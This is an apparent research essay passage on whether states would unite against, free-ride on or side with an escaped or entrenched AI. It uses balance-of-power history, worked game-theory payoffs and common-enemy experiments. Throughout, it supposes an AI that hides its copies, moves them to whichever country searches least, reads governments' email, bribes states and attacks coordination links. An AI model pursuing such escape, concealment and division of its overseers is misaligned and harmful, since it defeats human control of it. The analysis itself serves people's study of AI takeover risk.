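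An entrenched AI would probably divide a country more than an invading army would. A search for the AI could disrupt banks and hospitals, and the companies renting machines to it would lose a customer. Politicians who doubted the threat, or who wanted the AI's help against their opponents, would oppose the search. A government with a small majority could easily decide to monitor the AI and do little else.

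A government may also have more urgent enemies than the rising power. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that a state facing a would-be hegemon must consider its neighbours too. Troops sent against the hegemon cannot guard the border, and a hostile neighbour may ally with the hegemon. If the neighbour is the greater danger, siding with the hegemon can be safer, as Ahaz thought it was for Judah. Frendem tests his theory on Austria's policy towards France in seven wars between 1683 and 1797 and reports that it predicts that policy well. He says Austria's conduct in the later coalitions also fits, but he leaves those wars out of the test. The theory would apply to any government that feared a rival state more than the AI, as most governments probably would at first.

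Even governments that agree about the danger face a *collective-action problem*, because all of them gain if somebody stops the rising power, so each is tempted to leave the job to others. Prussia stayed at peace for eleven years while Austria and Britain bore much of the burden of fighting France. The temptation should be weaker for some measures against an AI, because a government that clears the AI from its own data centres makes its own country safer whatever the others do. It would be stronger for measures that mainly help foreigners, such as giving up a profitable customer or revealing that its spies have found the AI in a neighbour's network.

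Some rising powers moved fast enough to defeat a coalition before all its members had joined the fight. In November 1805 Prussia sent its minister Christian von Haugwitz to Napoleon with terms and a threat to join Austria and Russia. Napoleon put him off for some days and meanwhile won the battle of Austerlitz. Haugwitz then signed an agreement under which Prussia accepted Hanover, a possession of the British king, from Napoleon. Prussia went to war with France the following year, but French troops were in Berlin less than two weeks after the battle of Jena, before the Russians could help.

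Escaped agents could finish an attack before any government could call a meeting, but they would have conquered nothing, and governments could respond afterwards. An entrenched AI would worry them more if it was growing quickly. Fiammenghi argues that a rising power at first becomes safer as it grows, then less safe as others unite against it, and finally safer again once no group of states can defeat it and the others have no choice but to join it. His argument is theoretical, though Rome's rise fits it fairly well. If he is right, governments can usefully unite only during the middle stage, and an AI that grew fast enough might pass through that stage in months, whereas Napoleon's enemies had more than twenty years to unite against him.

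The coalitions against Napoleon also had a leader he couldn't reach. The Channel and the Royal Navy protected Britain, so it could lose its allies and recruit them again a few years later. No government would have that kind of distance from an AI. To lead a coalition against one, a state would need military and government networks that the AI couldn't enter, and enough money to pay other countries for what they gave up.

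### Opponents who could be bargained with and outlived

Levy and Thompson warn that the patterns they found probably depend on arrangements specific to the European and global systems of the last five centuries. Applying those patterns to an AI is a much larger extrapolation than applying them to Assyria or Qin. Those were human powers. Diplomats could bargain with them, and a coalition could hope to outlast their rulers.

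In November 1813 the coalition offered to leave France its "natural frontiers" of the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees. Napoleon hesitated, and the offer lapsed. The following April his marshals refused to fight on and the French Senate deposed him. The coalition could then make peace with a new king, who accepted roughly the borders of 1792, and within months a French minister was negotiating at the Congress of Vienna. An AI might have no commanders who could refuse to fight and no senate that could depose it. Its copies might disagree with one another, but governments couldn't count on some of them to overthrow the rest and sign a treaty.

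Human conquerors also die, and Alexander the Great's generals began fighting over his empire soon after his death in 323 BCE. An AI has no natural lifespan, so a government that submitted to one could not expect it to die and leave heirs who might offer better terms. Governments might still outlast an entrenched AI that fell behind newer models. Outlasting a dominant AI would be much harder, because it could improve itself or take over the laboratories that develop new models.

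Napoleon's enemies were able to keep fighting after five defeats because he left most of them in existence. At Tilsit in 1807 Prussia lost about half its territory, but it kept its king, its officials and a small army, and within six years it was fighting him again. Napoleon needed other states to supply him with soldiers and money. A dominant AI might need much less from the governments it defeated, and so have less reason to leave them the means to fight again.

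## When does a state gain more by resisting than by giving in?

In late 1805, Prussia had to decide whether to fight Napoleon, side with him or wait. The choice was hard partly because it would affect who won and what Prussia could claim afterwards.

Robert Powell modeled this kind of choice mathematically in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). A threatened state can put more of its own resources into arms, bargain with the threatening state or draw on the strength of others. In his model of alignment, one state attacks another, and a third must decide whether to balance by helping the defender, bandwagon with the attacker or wait. Joining either side uses up resources in fighting, but it makes that side more likely to win and gives the third state a claim on the gains. A state that waits avoids those losses but may then have to deal with the victor alone.

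A state's best choice depends on how much more effective forces become when states combine them. Two armies may be no stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths, or they may be much stronger, for example if one can hold the enemy in place while the other attacks. Economists call the second case *increasing returns to scale*.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are this report's, not Powell's. States A, B and C have strengths of 30, 20 and 10, and an AI has a strength of 40. They are fighting over a prize worth 100, which the winners divide in proportion to their strength. The losers get nothing. A side's chance of winning is its strength squared, divided by the sum of both sides' squared strengths. Squaring gives a side twice as strong as its opponent odds of four to one instead of two to one. A and B have already decided to resist the AI, and C has to pick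 a side.

If C joins A and B, the coalition has a strength of 60. Its chance of winning is 60² / (60² + 40²), which is 3,600 / 5,200, or 69%. C supplies 10 of the 60, so it would get a sixth of the prize, or 16.7, if the coalition won. C's expected share is therefore 69% of 16.7, or 11.5.

If C joins the AI, each side has a strength of 50 and an even chance of winning. C supplies 10 of its side's 50 and would get 20 if that side won, so it expects 10, which is less than it would expect in the coalition.

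If the AI's strength is 80 instead, the coalition's chance of winning falls to 3,600 / (3,600 + 6,400), or 36%, and C expects 36% of 16.7, which is 6.0. If C joins the AI, their combined strength is 90 against 50, and their chance of winning is 8,100 / (8,100 + 2,500), or 76%. C's share would be a ninth of the prize, or 11.1, so C expects 8.5 and does better by siding with the AI.

That is true only if the AI shares the prize as promised. If C gets nothing when the AI breaks its promise, joining is worth 8.5 multiplied by the chance that the AI keeps it. This exceeds 6.0 only when that chance is above about 71%. The last column of the table gives this threshold for AIs of other strengths.

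| AI's strength | Coalition's chance of winning | C expects with the coalition | C expects with the AI | Chance of a kept promise that C needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 15.0 | 8.8 | None is high enough |
| 40 | 69% | 11.5 | 10.0 | None is high enough |
| 50 | 59% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 100% |
| 60 | 50% | 8.3 | 9.5 | 88% |
| 80 | 36% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 71% |
| 100 | 26% | 4.4 | 7.5 | 59% |

The change comes when the AI's strength is 50, the combined strength of A and B. Leaving promises aside, C does better on whichever side is stronger. This is the opposite of Waltz's advice to join the weaker side, because the only danger from the stronger side in this example is that the AI might break its promise. The table also shows that the stronger the AI is, the less C has to trust it before joining makes sense.

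Without the squaring, C's choice makes no difference, because joining the bigger side raises its chance of winning and shrinks its share of the prize by the same factor. Against an AI of 40, the coalition's chance would be 60/100 and C's share 10/60, which multiply to 10/100. If C joined the AI, its chance would be 50/100 and its share 10/50, which also multiply to 10/100. C expects 10 either way, or 7.1 either way if the AI's strength is 80. C would do better to follow Waltz's advice and resist if force combined even less well. If only the square root of strength counted, C would expect 7.7 from resisting the AI of 80 and 6.4 from joining it.

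A lot depends on which case an AI resembles. Hunting for its copies probably has increasing returns, since the AI could rebuild from any country left unsearched. Other work benefits less from extra states. For example, three intelligence services analysing the same stolen file may learn hardly more than one. Even a weak state might add a lot to the AI's side, since it could supply things the AI can't easily get, such as a legal address and uninterrupted power. I would guess that squaring is more accurate than simple addition for an entrenched AI, but nobody has measured it.

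### What the promises are worth

A coalition can break its promises too. In 36 BC Octavian pushed Lepidus, the weakest of the three men then ruling Rome, out of their partnership while Mark Antony stood by. If C thinks A and B are only 80% likely to give it its share, resisting the AI of 80 is worth 4.8 to C, and C needs only a 57% chance that the AI will keep its word to do as well by giving in.

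In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Ivan Savic and Zachary Shirkey argue that all balancing results from commitment problems, because states would rather strike a bargain if they could trust the rising state to keep it. If China could irrevocably renounce its claims in the South China Sea, for example, Southeast Asian governments would have little reason to give up trade with China to resist it. Savic and Shirkey define balancing narrowly, as gathering military resources against a threat that has not yet materialised. Their claim is more plausible for balancing of this kind than for raids on an AI system that is already doing damage.

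An AI's growth would make its promises worth less even if it always divided the prize in proportion to strength. Suppose C joins when the AI's strength is 40, expecting a fifth of the prize if they win. If the AI's strength doubles before they divide the prize and C's stays the same, C's share under the same rule falls to a ninth. With an even chance of winning, joining is then worth 5.6 to C instead of 10.

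Savic and Shirkey also find that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. A government that knows an opponent's strength can work out how large a response it would need. In the example, a coalition needs three times the AI's strength for a 90% chance of winning. Governments certain that the AI was hostile, but unsure whether its strength was 20 or 80, would not know whether to assemble 60 or 240. This finding challenges Walt's heavy emphasis on intentions, and it suggests that an AI could make it harder for governments to plan a response by hiding its machines.

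### Leaving the fighting to others

So far we have assumed that C loses nothing by fighting. If it loses 2 whichever side it fights on, the comparison and the 71% threshold stay the same. But an AI might want only electricity and silence from C. If C loses 2 by resisting and nothing by joining, it expects 9.5 from resisting the AI of 40 and 10 from joining it, so it would join if it trusted the AI almost completely. With the AI of 80, C would join if it saw at least a 47% chance that the AI would keep its promise.

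Once fighting is costly, C may prefer to stay out, because much of what the winners would gain is safety from the AI, which they could hardly keep from C. Suppose C gets its sixth of the prize whenever the AI loses, whether or not C helped. Without C, A and B have a combined strength of 50 against the AI's 40 and a 61% chance of winning, so C expects 10.2 from waiting. Fighting would bring it 11.5 before costs, so C fights only if its costs are below about 1.4.

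For the three states together, C's help is worth much more than that. It raises the chance of victory by about 8 percentage points, which is worth 8.3, but 6.9 of this goes to A and B. If fighting would cause C losses of 3, C stays out, even though the three would gain about 5 overall if it joined. This is the *free-rider problem*, one of the reasons Christensen and Snyder give for buck-passing. They also point out that buck-passing lets an aggressor eliminate its opponents one at a time. If A and B fought the AI of 40 without C and lost, C would then face it alone, with a 6% chance of winning.

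States that join an alliance may still contribute too little to it. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* models three players who each divide their resources between fighting and productive use. The winner takes whatever the loser has not spent on arms, and allies divide the spoils according to what each contributed. If all three start with equal resources and two of them ally, the model's formulas imply that each ally spends about 30% of its resources on the fight, while their opponent, with no ally to rely on, spends 74%. The alliance therefore has only a 44% chance of winning, despite having twice the opponent's resources.

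Distrust between allies helps them against the outsider. If there is an even chance that the alliance will collapse into a three-way fight, each ally arms partly against the other and spends 46% of its resources, which raises their chance of defeating the outsider to 56%. Distrust may also shift the burden to the weaker ally. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, with the same even chance of collapse, the weaker ally spends 45% of its resources and the stronger one only 35%, because the weaker has more to fear if the alliance breaks up. This reverses the pattern observed by the economist Mancur Olson, in which small members of a group tend to exploit large ones by letting them pay for what everyone enjoys.

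I doubt this result carries over fully to an AI. In the model, the arms a state buys out of fear of its ally work equally well against the common enemy. Extra tanks on the border between A and B would not help find an AI's copies, though better network defences might help each state against both its ally and the AI.

The opposite danger, chain-ganging, arises when each ally is too important to lose. In Waltz's example, quoted by Christensen and Snyder, Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war in 1914 because losing it would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In the worked example, A supplies half the coalition's strength. If A rashly attacked the AI, which has a strength of 40, by itself and lost, B and C would have a 36% chance of winning together, compared with 69% for all three. B and C might therefore do better to join A's war even if they had advised against it.

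*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) rejects the logic and main example of chain-ganging theory, citing later research on the First World War and on how allies restrain one another. Restraining an ally might be easier in a conflict with an AI than it was in 1914. If the machines A wanted to raid were in the territory of its ally B, A would need B's consent or would have to attack B.

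### When defeat means extinction

If a victorious AI would kill everyone, including the people of any state that had helped it, C has nothing to gain from joining it and resists however strong it is. C is less tempted to free-ride, but still has some reason to. Against the AI of strength 80, C's help raises the chance of survival from 28% to 36%. A government that believed these figures would accept heavy losses for those 8 percentage points, but it would still prefer A and B to achieve the same gain without its help.

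C has more reason to join the AI if it thinks the AI would destroy its opponents but might spare its friends. Suppose destruction counts as a loss of 100 for C. If C resists the AI of 80, it has a 36% chance of gaining 16.7 and a 64% chance of being destroyed, so its expected payoff is −58. If C joins, the AI's side has a 76% chance of winning, and C then gains 11.1 if the AI keeps its promise and loses 100 if it doesn't. If A and B win instead, C is assumed to gain nothing but survive. Joining is then the better choice if the AI has more than about a 22% chance of keeping its promise, compared with 71% when only the prize was at stake.

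Higher stakes can therefore push a frightened government to side with the AI. Warning state C that a dominant AI might destroy whole countries would strengthen the coalition against the AI only if C also believed that it could not save itself by helping the AI.

### Why early action is cheap and hard to agree

Suppose the AI starts at a strength of 10 and gains another 10 each year, while the three states stay as they are. If everyone grew at the same rate, nothing would change, because only the ratio of strengths matters. At the start, A could fight the AI alone with a 90% chance of winning. A year later, the same chance would require all three states. Once the AI reached 40, a 90% chance would require a strength of 120, twice the states' combined strength. In the fifth year, the AI would become stronger than A and B together, and C would have its first reason to change sides.

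All three would do best to act at the start, but agreement is least likely then, partly because C's help matters least when the AI is weak. Against an AI of strength 20, A and B already have an 86% chance of winning, and C raises it to 90%. C's own share of that improvement is worth 0.6, less than half of what it was against the AI of strength 40, so smaller losses from fighting are enough to keep C out. C's help is worth most to the others when the AI's strength is about 50 or 60, which is also when joining the AI starts to be worthwhile.

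C also can't be sure that the AI will grow. If the AI would otherwise stay harmless, C keeps its 16.7 by doing nothing. Suppose that C loses 3 by acting against an AI of 20, which leaves it an expected 12. If C waits and the AI does grow to 80, C resists later with the same loss and expects to keep only 3. Acting now is better only if C puts the chance of growth above about 34%. A government that put it at 25% would be right to wait, even if a neighbour that put it at 50% was urging it to act.

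Savic and Shirkey find that states are more tempted to put off balancing than to leave it to others. They argue that Britain and France delayed in the 1930s mainly because each hoped that rearmament would let it face Germany on better terms in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938, whereas Christensen and Snyder argue that each was waiting for the other to act. Delay against an AI might be reasonable if new tools for finding or disabling it were improving faster than the AI was. In the example, the tools are not improving at all, so every year of delay makes things worse.

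Savic and Shirkey also argue that a rising power's move provokes more resistance the more it adds to that power's capacity to attack. A new tank division alarms the neighbours more than new fortifications do, and Britain and France gave little weight to the offensive value of the Rhineland and the Sudetenland. An AI that rented a few more servers each month might never take a step large enough to make governments resist.

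The threat of a coalition might not slow such an AI either. Savic and Shirkey reason that counter-arming is less likely to deter a state that wants something for its own sake than one that wants an advantage over others, because counter-arming takes away only the advantage. If the AI sought computing power just to finish some task, its neighbours' arming might not deter it. To slow it, governments would have to take the machines away or cut off the money that paid for them.

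A and B could still pay C to help early. Against the AI of 20, C's entry is worth about 3.2 to them, so if it costs C 3, they could cover 2.4 of that and come out slightly ahead. That leaves very little room for haggling over who pays, or for A to doubt that C has really searched its data centres. Against the AI of 40, C's help is worth 6.9 to A and B, which makes the bargain much easier to strike, but by then their chance of winning with that help is 69% instead of 90%.

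## Would a common enemy bring rival states together?

States A, B and C had no quarrel with one another, but the U.S. and Chinese governments, which could contribute most to a fight against an autonomous AI, each plan for a possible war with the other. Many people have hoped that an outside threat would make such rivals set aside their differences.

Georg Simmel, a German sociologist, argued in the early 1900s that conflict with outsiders draws a group together. Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, built on his work in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) and added that leaders may look for an enemy abroad to reduce unrest at home. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (2012), De Jaegher and Hoyer trace the idea to these two sociologists.

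Coser thought that an enemy would unite a group only if its members had considered the group worth preserving before the conflict began and saw the threat as aimed at all of them. Otherwise the conflict could break the group up. Rival governments might meet neither condition. Few of them put humanity's survival ahead of their own country's, and an AI might threaten one country years before it threatened another.

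Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1987 that he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish if we were facing an alien threat" (quoted by the blogger Hammons, 2015). He then called war an alien force that was already among us. Reagan was pleading for peace and offered no evidence that an alien threat would make states set aside their differences.

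### What models and experiments find

Economists have tried to work out when the common-enemy effect should occur. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews work including models in which the enemy makes each player's effort more critical and experiments on competing groups. It defines an enemy to include nature as well as people, but in the 2012 model it matters a great deal whether the players face nature or other people.

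Suppose, as an illustration, that two countries share something worth 3 to each of them, and either can pay 2 to defend its own part. A storm strikes one country at random, and if that country has no defences, both lose everything. If both pay, each ends up with 1. If only one pays, they have an even chance of surviving, so the one that paid expects −0.5 and the other expects 1.5. If neither pays, both end up with 0. Each country does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays, even though both would be better off if both paid. This is called a *prisoner's dilemma*.

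If the storm is replaced by an attacker who looks for the undefended country and strikes there, a country that drops its defences while the other keeps them up gets 0 instead of 1, so it has a reason to maintain them. The game is now a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Cooperation becomes possible because an intelligent attacker is certain to exploit any gap.

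An AI that moved its copies to whichever country searched least would be an attacker of this kind. A government could not free-ride on its neighbours' searches, because the copies would move to its own data centres. But a stag hunt can also end with nobody cooperating. In the example, a country should pay only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. With twenty countries, even if each thinks every other is independently 95% likely to pay, the chance that all nineteen others pay is only 38%, so each would do better not to pay.

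De Jaegher and Hoyer also show that the attacker would do better to strike at random if it could commit to doing so, because the defenders would then free-ride again. An AI might make that commitment by releasing a self-spreading program that it could not steer.

Later models give less support to the hope that a common enemy would unite states. De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, finds that a harsher threat can discourage cooperation when the defenders' efforts depend heavily on one another and cooperating requires little sacrifice. Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), in *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, find that an enemy able to cut links can lead players to build a stronger network or can make the network fall apart. One reason it can fall apart is that the enemy automatically targets a lone link. If two intelligence services were the first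 to connect their systems for tracking an AI, the AI might well attack that connection before others could join.

Experiments mostly find that people cooperate more when their group faces rivals, though the effect is often modest. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, put 120 people in Canada into groups of three. In each round the group risked losing its earnings, and members could reduce the risk by paying into a common fund. Half the groups read that the danger came from rival firms and half that it came from an uncertain economy, but the money at stake was the same. Those told about rivals paid in about 7 percentage points more of their money. The gap shrank as the danger grew and disappeared at the highest levels. If this carries over to governments, they would cooperate more if they saw an AI as an adversary rather than a technical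 fault, at least until disaster looked close.

Barclay and Benard also let players pay to make the danger look worse than it was, and most groups did. High-ranking players spent more on this than others when the danger came from rivals. Governments know that leaders exaggerate threats. If Washington announced that an AI was loose and asked for access to Chinese data centres, Beijing might suspect that the warning was exaggerated or served some other purpose.

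Shared danger can also make people less cooperative. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, describe a game in which helping one's own group harms a competing group. When the instructions presented the competition as a threat to the whole group, cooperation among the more generous players rose from 33% without a competing group to 55% with one. When they presented it as a threat to each player's own earnings, cooperation fell from 61% to 31%. Weisel and Zultan see the same pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Americans in general rallied to President Bush but people with personal ties to the victims were less likely to support him. A government that had been willing to lend its engineers might similarly keep them at home once its own power grid was failing.

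Competition with outsiders seems to make partners cooperate more, even without a prize. In an experiment reported in *Unity Through Rivalry* (Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, 2026), 94 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Players cooperated in 55% of first rounds when their pair competed against other pairs with no prize, compared with 39% without competition. Over all rounds the figures were 36% and 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

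In nearly all these experiments, the participants were strangers with no past quarrel who were already on the same team, whereas rival governments would have to become a team first. There is a little evidence that a common enemy helps with this. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes a memory test in which people were less likely to confuse speakers of the same race or sex if the speakers had been discussing a common enemy, which suggests that participants were paying less attention to race and sex. But that is a much smaller change than sharing military secrets with a rival.

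### Hitler and the coronavirus

The American–Soviet alliance of 1941 to 1945 is the best evidence that a common enemy can unite rivals. The United States had refused to recognise the Soviet government until 1933. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, and for almost two years the Soviet Union supplied Germany with oil and grain. Within five months of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, Roosevelt had extended American military aid to Moscow. During the war the United States sent supplies worth about $11 billion, including some 400,000 trucks and jeeps. In 1943 Stalin dissolved the Comintern, the organisation through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties.

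The alliance against Hitler formed late, however. He had conquered France by the summer of 1940, yet Stalin kept supplying him until German troops crossed the Soviet border. The United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. By then neither country could stay out. An AI that avoided attacking great powers directly might never force them to fight it.

The allies also fought mostly on separate fronts, which required little trust. Sharing bases was harder. American bombers began using airfields in Soviet Ukraine in June 1944, but when Poles in Warsaw rose against the Germans that August, Stalin refused for weeks to let planes land there after dropping supplies to the Poles. The Americans hid their atomic bomb project from him, though his spies had already found it. Hunting an AI might be more like sharing the airfields, because one side's inspectors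 could need access to the other's data centres.

The wartime alliance against Germany broke down soon after Germany's defeat. In March 1947, President Truman was asking Congress for money to keep Greece and Turkey from falling under Soviet control. Allies fighting an AI might not know when they had won, since one hidden copy could be enough to restart it. That doubt might hold a coalition together for longer, but it could also lead each member to accuse the others of keeping a copy.

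COVID-19 did not bring the United States and China together, even though it killed people in nearly every country and neither government stood to gain from its spread. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump called it "the Chinese virus". That month, the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States wanted it to say "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council did not pass a resolution on the pandemic until July, largely because the United States and China disagreed over mentioning the World Health Organization. COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines among countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

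In De Jaegher and Hoyer's terms, the virus was closer to the storm than to the attacker, and a government could partly protect its own people by closing borders and buying up masks. The virus also had a country of origin, which gave the two governments a new dispute. An AI would have a home state too, and if that were the United States or China, the other government could blame its rival from the start.

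Impersonal enemies don't always divide rivals, though. In the middle of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980. The Soviet Union gave large amounts of vaccine, and an American doctor ran the programme. Neither government had to weaken its defences to take part. (Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later revealed that it had meanwhile been producing smallpox as a weapon.)

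### Zombies and flying saucers

Political scientists have also considered enemies that are not human. In *Theories of International Politics and Zombies* (2011), a humorous book with a serious use, Daniel Drezner asks what each main school of thought about world politics would predict if zombies began attacking the living.

Realists, as he presents them, would expect little to change. Strong states would defend themselves, and zombies would overrun weak ones. Some governments would leave the fighting to others, and some would use the emergency as cover, as China might to occupy Taiwan. Eventually humans and zombies would coexist uneasily. Liberals, who think that states can cooperate for mutual gain, would expect states to form an international body to fight the zombies, because an outbreak in one country soon spreads to its neighbours. This body would contain the zombies but not eliminate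 them, since some governments would hide outbreaks or leave the work to others. Constructivists, who hold that states' interests depend on shared ideas, would expect the outcome to depend on the ideas people formed early on. People might come to see humanity as one community, or they might panic and turn on one another.

The liberal version fits escaped agents fairly well, because computer security teams already share the problem of infections that cross borders. The comparison is much weaker for an entrenched AI, which, unlike a zombie, might offer a government money or a rival's secrets in return for being left alone. Governments might also suspect one another of working with the AI, whereas Drezner's governments can be sure that none of them is working with the zombies.

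In *Sovereignty and the UFO* (2008), a seriously intended paper, Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall ask why governments show so little interest in unidentified flying objects when nobody has ruled out that some come from another world. They answer that modern states rest on the assumption that only humans can rule, so officials cannot take the possibility of alien visitors seriously without casting doubt on their own authority. They argue that proof of a visit would also create great pressure for a single human response, perhaps even a world government, and separate states would lose their reason to exist. Reagan expected an alien threat to unite the world, and Wendt and Duvall see the prospect of such unity as one reason why governments prefer not to investigate.

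A simpler explanation is that the evidence for alien visitors is poor. American intelligence agencies published a report on unidentified objects in June 2021, and the state kept its authority. Governments have also addressed dangerous AI publicly. In September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents. Wendt and Duvall's argument may still apply to what officials would be willing to say in a crisis. Most would probably find it easier to call the system malware or accuse a foreign power than to tell the public that a machine was pursuing its own goals and nobody could stop it.

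### Humanity's survival and each state's

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, used realism to argue for cooperation in a 2023 study of why great powers fail to treat dangers to humanity as security threats. Realists such as Waltz assume that every state wants to survive. No state can survive the end of humanity, so a danger to humanity is a danger to every state. If realists are right about what states want, rivals should act together against such a danger, and their failure to do so is a problem for realism.

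*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Sears's premise but not his conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The US government believes that if it goes ahead, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of the system and humanity will perish. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one. It would consider that equally bad, whether China lost control of the system or used it to dominate. A government that cares only about its own survival will take the 10% risk, even though doing so endangers everyone.

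The same reasoning can keep a state out of a coalition against an AI that already exists. Imagine a government that thinks the AI has a 10% chance of destroying everyone if the government stays out and a 4% chance if it helps. Helping means opening its military networks to foreign inspectors, which it thinks would raise the chance of a rival conquering it from 2% to 10%. Counting either disaster as the end of the state, and ignoring the small chance of both, staying out carries a 12% risk and helping a 14% risk. The government therefore stays out, even though it accepts that the AI could kill everybody. It would join if the coalition could do its work without weakening the government's defences.

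A government that thought the AI was the greater danger over twenty years might still act against its rival first, as Ahaz of Judah did, because a country that loses a war now can't fight the AI later.

Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. When scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Few governments would go that far. Sears's argument was soon tested in 1946, when the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Both had good reason to fear a nuclear war, but each was more afraid of being vulnerable to the other.

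### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that rivals could agree not to build a superintelligence. They argue that a race could provoke an attack by the losing side, end in loss of control, or give the few people who controlled the system enough power to destroy democracy at home. A state that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected its rival to. They call this a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. With their numbers, one state's payoffs are as follows:

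| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table appears to have the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that raced.)

The state does better by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race in both cases. With these payoffs, the state only needs to see more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. That threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint, and would rise to 50% if the value were 3. Katzke and Futerman are right that their argument works even if states only mildly prefer restraint, but each state would then need much more confidence in the other. They want inspections to provide that confidence.

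Their paper is about building a superintelligence, not fighting one. Once an AI is loose, each state may be tempted to pass the buck, leaving others to fight it. If either the United States or China could alone destroy an entrenched AI, the two would be in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If copies of the AI in either country could rebuild the whole system, each would need the other's help, and the situation would be closer to a trust dilemma.

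Inspections might be harder too. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be large and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, whereas an entrenched AI could be running on rented machines alongside ordinary customers' programs. And if a state tried to defeat that AI by building a stronger one, its rivals would have to treat this as restarting the race.

### Forty-three games

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all of which want to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

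Players typically split into national blocs, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players made agreements to slow down and focus on safety, but they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. They also stole one another's models or secrets in almost every game. Good endings nearly always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

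These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games and designed them partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The earliest games took place two years before ChatGPT came out. The game is also about a race, so rival players see each other as the problem from the start. In contrast, players in the RAND exercise were responding to an attack, and they wanted to work with China.

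Over the four years, the facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depended on an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A coalition against an AI would probably need a similar guarantee. The United States and China are unlikely to open their data centres to each other without some assurance that whichever came out of the fight stronger would leave the other alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that few researchers have studied how to write such an agreement.

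## Why might a state take the AI's side?

Members of a coalition against an AI could also switch to the AI's side. Walt explains switching sides by fear, Schweller by the hope of gain, and Steven David by the threat a ruler faces from enemies at home. Each explanation fits a different kind of government, and each kind would want something different from an AI.

### Fear

According to Schweller, Walt expects states to give in more readily if they are weak, if they have no ally they can count on, or if the war is nearly over. A small country could meet the first two conditions if its banks and power stations ran on networks that it couldn't defend and its allies couldn't repair in time. To get the country to give in, the AI would only have to offer to leave those networks alone.

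An AI's offer to spare a state is worth something only if the AI can do serious damage and can also hold back. Escaped agents may be unable to hold back if no single agent can call off the rest. An entrenched AI might frighten a small state without allies, but probably not one that could borrow engineers from a large ally. A dominant AI could frighten any state. Once it had beaten the strongest states, the others would see the war as nearly over.

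Schweller describes another kind of fear. A state caught between two coalitions may want to be on the winning side, even if neither side is especially threatening, because the losers will suffer whoever they are. In 1701, early in the War of the Spanish Succession, Italian states went over to Austria after its army beat the French at Chiari, although they weren't particularly attached to either dynasty. If governments thought this way about an AI, one failed raid could lead several to change sides, even if it did the coalition little material harm.

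Schweller also warns that a state forced into an alliance will desert at the first opportunity, as Prussia deserted Napoleon in 1813. An AI might be less vulnerable to this than Napoleon was. The Prussian general who made his own truce with the Russians could negotiate in private, but an AI that could read a government's email might learn of such talks as soon as they began.

### Gain

Schweller calls a state *revisionist* if it wants to improve its position, for example by recovering a lost province. He compares lesser revisionists to jackals following a lion. Louis XIV of France recruited such followers before he attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the mouth of the Scheldt, paid several German princes and won over Sweden. Most of these governments had recently opposed him. Schweller presents this as a success, which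 it was at first, but by the time England made a separate peace in 1674, Austria and Spain were fighting on the Dutch side.

An entrenched AI with enough money could try to buy a state's support. It might offer cash, stolen research or engineering work, though it would have no territory to give away. A government that was under sanctions, or too far behind its rivals in technology to catch up, might accept. A rich country that depends on trade with the coalition against the AI would have less to gain and more to lose.

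In return, the AI might ask for machines to run on, though hosting it would create other problems. It might instead ask only that the government stay out of the coalition against it. Schweller observes that an aggressor who is already stronger than its opponents doesn't need active help, so it lets other states take some of the spoils in exchange for not joining its opponents. He thinks Hitler did this with the Soviet Union and other states. A state might find this deal attractive because it wouldn't have to act and could deny any agreement.

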